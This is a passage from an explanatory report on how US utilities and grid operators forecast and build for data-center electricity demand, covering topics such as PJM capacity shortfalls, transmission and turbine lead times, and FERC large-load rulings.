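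The drop from 30 GW to 13 GW may include real projects that moved to utilities with easier terms, as well as speculative ones. Those moves would improve AEP Ohio's forecast without changing the national total. Tariffs will improve national forecasts more if neighboring utilities adopt similar terms.

### The national forecast since 2022

Planners' forecast of five-year growth in national peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the newest edition listed in Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*. RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises* gives 128 GW for 2024, citing that year's edition. The 64 GW figure covers only forecasts filed with federal regulators, so the 128 GW figure probably includes updates that utilities published later.

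Data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW. Wilson and colleagues think this is about 25 GW too high, mainly because the investment bank TD Cowen had estimated about 65 GW from expected shipments of computer chips. A tracker of individual projects gave a similar figure, about 60 GW scheduled to open before 2029.

Chip shipments are a useful check because each chip can be installed in only one place, even if a developer requests power for the same project in five. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, then ten million chips need 15 GW. The check depends on a good forecast of chip production, though, and TD Cowen's dates from mid-2024. Subtracting the full 25 GW would still leave growth of 141 GW, nearly four times what planners expected in 2023.

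In the 1970s, planners misjudged how millions of existing customers would react to higher prices and a weak economy, and they took a decade to correct the mistake. Today the likely cause of error is that planners are unsure how many of the new customers are real. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, explain that developers have good reason to apply to several utilities at once, because they don't know which will offer power soonest. If every utility counts the project, the national total includes it several times. Power plant developers also submit multiple applications, and fewer than a quarter of the plants they have proposed have ever operated.

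Demand for AI is uncertain too, since nobody knows whether it will keep growing faster than chip efficiency. Utilities' incentives have also changed since the period Hudson studied, when many had more reason to forecast low. Regulated utilities earn a return on what they invest, so a high forecast can justify spending that increases their profits.

When utilities forecast too little demand, customers may have to wait years for a connection, and in the worst case the grid runs short of power. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed demand in California above what planners had prepared for, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days. The outages show how quickly a shortage reaches ordinary customers, but they are only a partial guide to what would happen if planners underestimated data centers, because the immediate cause was extreme weather, along with other factors.

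In 1980, GAO advised planning for a range of forecasts, but utilities in only 10 of 42 states gave regulators a range. The Bulletin's article recommends much the same approach for data centers. If a new power plant is useful in seven of nine scenarios, it is probably worth building, and the utility can use deposits and minimum payments to protect its other customers in the remaining two. Planning for a range seems wiser than trying to find the single correct forecast.

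### What better reporting could fix

The House task force's request for voluntary reporting has produced some results, including EIA's pilot studies and its plan for a mandatory survey. Companies had disclosed little on their own. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data-center operators. Only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

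Maksimov wants Congress to require standardized reporting, and there is a precedent. During the 1973–74 oil crisis, the government relied on figures that energy companies volunteered, and witnesses told Congress that nobody could say how serious the shortage was. Congress responded by creating the agencies that became EIA.

In May 2026, the grid authority NERC issued its highest level of alert over data centers. The first action it called for was collecting detailed information about these loads.

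EIA's survey should help planners with the third step of their forecasts, estimating the share of requested power that data centers use. It won't show whether a developer has requested power for the same project in both Ohio and Georgia. To find that out, regulators need to compare customers' contracts across utilities and states. Pennsylvania has passed a law that gives its utility commission access to these contracts and encourages it to work with PJM and other states, so that planners don't count the same project twice.

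## How long power plants and transmission lines take to build

Even a perfect demand forecast is useful only if developers can build the necessary plants and lines in time. Lead times vary widely, although the House task force treated them as fixed, at five to ten years for a power plant and 15 to 20 for a transmission line. Around 2000, developers built gas plants in two or three years, while the newest nuclear reactors in Georgia took about 15. Developers spend much of the lead time waiting for permits, equipment or a grid connection.

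### How utilities built the postwar grid

In 1955 a typical private utility had a monopoly in its territory and owned the power plants, the transmission lines and the local wires. It forecast the load, chose sites for new plants and built the lines to them. State regulators let it charge customers enough to cover its reasonable costs and earn a return on its investment, so it could borrow cheaply and had a strong incentive to build. Regulators could stop it from charging customers for wasteful spending, but they had little reason to while prices were falling.

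Prices fell largely because plants kept getting bigger and more efficient. The largest generating units grew from about 200 megawatts in the early 1950s to 1,000 by 1965. The average fuel-burning plant turned about 24% of its fuel's energy into electricity in 1950 and about 33% by the mid-1960s. A utility could often lower its rates by adding a new plant.

Fast growth also limited the cost of overbuilding. A utility that built 10% too much would grow into the surplus in about 17 months if its load rose 7% a year, but would take 19 years if it rose 0.5% a year.

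Only some of these conditions remain. Utilities in most of the Southeast and much of the West still own power plants and recover the cost through rates. Many other states broke up the old monopolies in the late 1990s. The Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility regulator, explains that Pennsylvania made its utilities separate generation from delivery. The state now relies on markets run by PJM, and a company that builds a plant there is betting on future prices. Transmission owners still recover their costs through regulated rates almost everywhere. Steam plants stopped getting much more efficient in the 1960s, but solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper through mass production.

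*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), argues that comparisons with the 1950s to 1970s understate today's task because permitting is stricter, less land is available, and skilled labor and equipment are in short supply. Utilities also "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" after about 25 years of little growth, Gramlich of Grid Strategies told *Fortune* (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

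### Capacity added then and now

Utilities had about 70 GW of generating capacity in 1950, 170 GW in 1960 and 340 GW in 1970, so they added about 10 GW a year in the 1950s and 17 GW a year in the 1960s.

The next big boom came around 2000, when independent developers rushed to build gas plants for the new electricity markets. The country added 58 GW of capacity in 2002 alone. Demand then grew more slowly than the developers hoped, and three of the largest, Mirant, NRG and Calpine, had filed for bankruptcy by the end of 2005. Their investors took much of the loss, while customers in the Pacific Northwest are still paying for unfinished nuclear plants.

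Construction has picked up again. EIA counted 53 GW of new capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, including about 27 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries. In early 2026, developers planned to add a record 86 GW that year, including about 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and only 6 GW of gas.

A gigawatt of solar produces much less energy than a gigawatt of gas, so these totals make current construction look larger than it is. If solar runs at 25% of its capacity on average, wind at 35% and gas at 50%, the plants planned for 2026 would generate about 160 TWh a year, before subtracting the output of plants that retire. That exceeds the roughly 2% annual growth that EIA expects (about 90 TWh), but is much less than the 240 TWh or more that the utilities' 5.7% forecast would require.

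The task force was right to doubt that wind and solar alone could keep the grid reliable, but it underestimated how much they could contribute quickly. Most new batteries can run for only a few hours at full output. They can store solar power for the evening, which helps with summer peaks, but they can't supply the grid through a January week with little wind or sun.

In its capacity auction, PJM pays plant owners to be available in a future year, and credits each plant only with the output it can probably deliver when the risk of a shortage is highest. On that measure, PJM will get 46% of its capacity for 2028/2029 from gas, 20% from nuclear, 18% from coal, 2% from wind and 1% from solar (PJM, 2026).

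Gas plants also face delays because of a backlog of turbine orders. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, ended 2025 with about 80 GW of orders and reserved production slots, and it plans to produce about 20 GW a year. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years for a turbine and then still have to finish the plant. The task force's estimate of five to ten years is therefore reasonable for a large gas plant ordered today, although such a plant took half as long in 2000.

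Solar and battery projects take a year or two to build, but they often wait much longer for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant that opened in 2023 took nearly five years to go from applying for a connection to operating commercially, compared with less than two years for one that opened in 2008. Grid operators must study how each plant would affect the network, and one developer's withdrawal can change the costs for all the projects behind it in the queue.

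Developers can also learn late in the process how much they must pay for grid upgrades. RWE Clean Energy took a 125-megawatt solar and battery project in Maryland through several rounds of PJM studies, "only to discover significant unexpected network upgrade costs", said Laura Swett, chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), according to Utility Dive. FERC nevertheless rejected the company's complaint. *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency approved faster studies for MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, where plants and storage totaling about 125 GW are waiting to connect.

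### Transmission lines

Transmission supports the task force's case much more strongly. The United States completed 322 miles of high-voltage line in 2023 and 888 in 2024. In its 2024 planning study, the Department of Energy called for about 5,000 miles a year, more than five times the 2024 figure. By Grid Strategies' count, builders averaged about 1,700 miles a year in the first half of the 2010s and about 925 in the second half.

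Long transmission lines can now take decades to build, but some earlier ones took much less time. In 1964 Congress approved the Pacific Intertie, which links Columbia River dams to southern California, and its 846-mile direct-current line opened in 1970. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, began planning in 2006 but did not start construction until 2023.

Getting permission takes up most of the extra time. A developer may need approval from every state the line crosses, a federal environmental review if it crosses public land, and agreements with hundreds of landowners. Opponents can sue at several of these stages. The states also have to agree on who pays, which is hard when the towers are in one state and most of the power goes to another.

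Texas has built transmission lines much faster. In 2005 its legislature ordered new lines to bring wind power from the west of the state to its cities. Regulators approved a plan in 2008, and utilities finished about 3,600 miles of lines by early 2014. The lines stayed within one state, one regulator approved them, and customers across the ERCOT grid shared the cost of about $7 billion. The task force's figure of 15 to 20 years is realistic for a contested line across several states, but too pessimistic as a general rule.

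Equipment shortages have also become a bottleneck. Norris and colleagues cite waits of two to five years for transformers, up from less than a year in 2020. One federal power agency reported waits of up to five and a half years for high-voltage circuit breakers. These shortages delay even smaller projects that may not need a long transmission line, such as the substation for a new data center.

### Nuclear power

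US nuclear capacity rose from about 7 GW in 1970 to 100 GW in 1990, or nearly 5 GW a year. By 1978 utilities had ordered about 250 reactors. They later canceled more than 100, including every one ordered after 1973, as growth in demand slowed, interest rates rose and safety rules changed during construction. The reactors they finished often took far longer than planned. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, began building Watts Bar 2 in 1973, stopped work in 1985 and opened it in 2016.

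Georgia Power and its partners applied for a license to build two more reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2008. They expected the reactors to open in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $14 billion. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's builders started before the design was complete and had to train a new workforce, so later reactors could be cheaper if someone orders several of the same design.

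Restarting closed reactors is quicker than building new ones. Owners plan to reopen Palisades in Michigan, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they would supply about 2.2 GW, roughly as much as the new Vogtle units. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

Reactors with new designs are further off. TerraPower aims to open its 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming around 2030, and TVA plans a 300-megawatt one in Tennessee for the early 2030s. In October 2025 the federal government and the owners of Westinghouse, which designed the Vogtle reactors, announced a plan to build at least $80 billion worth of new reactors. A large reactor ordered at the end of 2026 would open around 2041 if it took as long as the Vogtle reactors, or in 2034 if builders halved that time.

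The task force was therefore right not to count on new reactors in the near term. Nuclear power could matter a lot in the late 2030s if buyers sign contracts well before then.

### Data centers that generate their own power

Technology companies have avoided some of these waits by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, engines or fuel cells. xAI started its first Memphis data center in 2024 with mobile gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Many factories generated their own electricity early in the twentieth century, but after World War II they increasingly bought it from the grid because power from utilities' large plants was cheaper.

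On-site power is faster mainly because the developer can use smaller generators that are available sooner and doesn't have to wait for new transmission lines. It usually costs more, and a site without a grid connection needs spare generators in case one fails. Large on-site plants also compete with utilities for turbines.

Arshad reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centers would need to get as much as 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid to keep their share of grid capacity steady through 2030. Howden thinks this is unlikely, and the growth rate behind the estimate looks too high. Howden says power to data centers has risen 19% a year since 2000. If their energy use had grown that fast from 61 TWh in 2006, it would have passed 1,600 TWh in 2025, about eight times the more plausible estimates.

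Many companies want to put a data center beside a power plant and keep a smaller grid connection for backup. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create three new services for such sites, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. A customer can reserve a fixed amount of firm grid power, take power that PJM may interrupt, or use an interim interruptible service. FERC also found that PJM's old rules did not fully account for customers with their own generators when planning how much capacity the region needs. If a data center's generator fails on a hot afternoon, its whole load can shift to the grid within seconds.

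### Data centers that cut their use at peak hours

Data centers can also connect sooner by agreeing to draw less power from the grid when supply is short. Utilities have long offered lower rates to factories that accept interruptions, but never to customers this large. A data center can switch to on-site generators, move computing to another region or pause work that isn't urgent.

Norris and colleagues estimated how much load the existing grid could accept on these terms. They studied 22 areas that cover 95% of national peak load, and added the same amount of new load to every hour of past demand. Whenever the total went above the seasonal peak that planners were already prepared to serve, they assumed the new customers would cut back by the excess. The share of their energy that these customers give up is:

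r = Σ max(0, D + L − P) / (8,760 × L)

Here D is existing load in a given hour, L is the new load, P is the peak planners are prepared for, and the sum covers every hour of the year. The researchers then found the largest L that kept r within a limit.

Suppose a region can serve a peak of 100 GW and adds 10 GW of data centers. If existing load exceeds 90 GW for 40 hours a year, by an average of 4 GW, the data centers would have to cut their use by 160 GWh a year. That is 0.18% of the 87,600 GWh they would use running at full power all year, so all 10 GW would fit within a 0.25% limit on such cuts.

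Nationally, the researchers found room for 76 GW of new load at a limit of 0.25%, 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. PJM alone has room for 18 GW at 0.5%. The 0.25% limit is equivalent to about 22 hours a year without power, but the cuts would be shallower and more numerous. They would last 1.7 hours on average, and the new customers would keep at least half their load in nearly 90% of the affected hours.

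The national figure of 76 GW is more than the 65 GW of data-center growth estimated from chip shipments for the rest of the decade. But it is an upper bound on what flexibility could do, because the study leaves out transmission limits and how quickly power plants can start or change their output. Existing plants would also have to run far more, since 76 GW of steady load uses about 660 TWh a year, or 16% of current US consumption. Norris and colleagues say the country will still need new plants and lines. Flexibility is most useful for connecting data centers while utilities build them.

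### Federal rules for connecting large loads

FERC regulates most interstate transmission, while states regulate retail sales and decide which power plants to allow. Data centers do not fit clearly under either authority. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large loads within 60 days or propose new ones. It asked for faster studies, protection against shifting transmission costs to others, terms for on-site generation and flexible customers, and a way to study data centers together with the plants that will serve them. The orders themselves did not change any rates or terms (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

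Some grid operators were already trying to speed up their reviews. In January and June, FERC approved fast-track processes for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, according to Troutman Energy Report. In November, PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). By comparison, some utilities have reported waits of seven to ten years for large customers, according to Norris and colleagues.

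FERC has been less willing to let PJM ration power. In March it rejected a request from PJM's independent market monitor to rule that PJM may refuse loads it can't serve reliably (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory.

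The legal objections may well be sound, but they leave PJM planning for customers it has no clear right to refuse or interrupt. PJM also owns no power plants and, unlike a postwar utility, can't build them. A 2025 Texas law goes further than PJM can by allowing ERCOT to have large new data centers cut off in an emergency.

### Signs of strain

PJM's July 2026 auction, for the year starting June 2028, fell 6,831 megawatts, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. The requirement is meant to limit shortages to one in ten years. PJM says a shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. The previous auction was the first to leave the whole region short, by about 6,500 megawatts.

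The price in PJM's auction reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day, yet the auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades. One reason is that PJM held the auction less than two years before the power was due, too late for anyone to order a large gas plant. A high price for a single year also gives investors little assurance about a plant that will take decades to pay off.

PJM wants to buy extra capacity in March 2027 under contracts of up to 15 years. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives a maximum average price of $555 per megawatt-day, 71% above the auction cap, and says the costs would be allocated according to growth in large loads. Long contracts would restore some of the security that postwar utilities had.

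Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 megawatts because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If they are right, more than nine tenths of the shortfall came from expected customers who won't arrive by 2028.

Longer-term forecasts are more alarming. Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that PJM warned in February of a shortfall of up to 60 GW over the next decade unless it gets many more plants. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's regulator. In the study's worst case, shortages occur on more than 13 days a year, compared with a standard of one day in ten years. Both warnings depend on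 the large-load forecasts that utilities have just begun to cut.

There is less sign of an immediate crisis. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC, in its November 2026 winter assessment, expected demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions of North America but classed none as high risk. NERC said supplies had improved since the previous winter. Parts of the Southeast were at elevated risk, and New England could run short of gas in severe cold.

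A Cornell University study described by Arshad estimates that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6% to 10% to the bill if utilities passed it on in full. The study also found that data centers paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth across four grids.

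Industrial customers in PJM face a sharper increase. A strategist at Unison Energy estimates that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reports. His company sells on-site power, so it benefits from such warnings, but PJM's auction price did rise about elevenfold over the same period.

New load doesn't always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that retail prices tended to rise less from 2019 to 2024 in states where load grew faster, because utilities could spread the cost of existing lines and plants over more sales. This effect depends on spare capacity, which PJM has run out of. Its customers will probably keep paying high prices until new plants open or the forecasts fall further.
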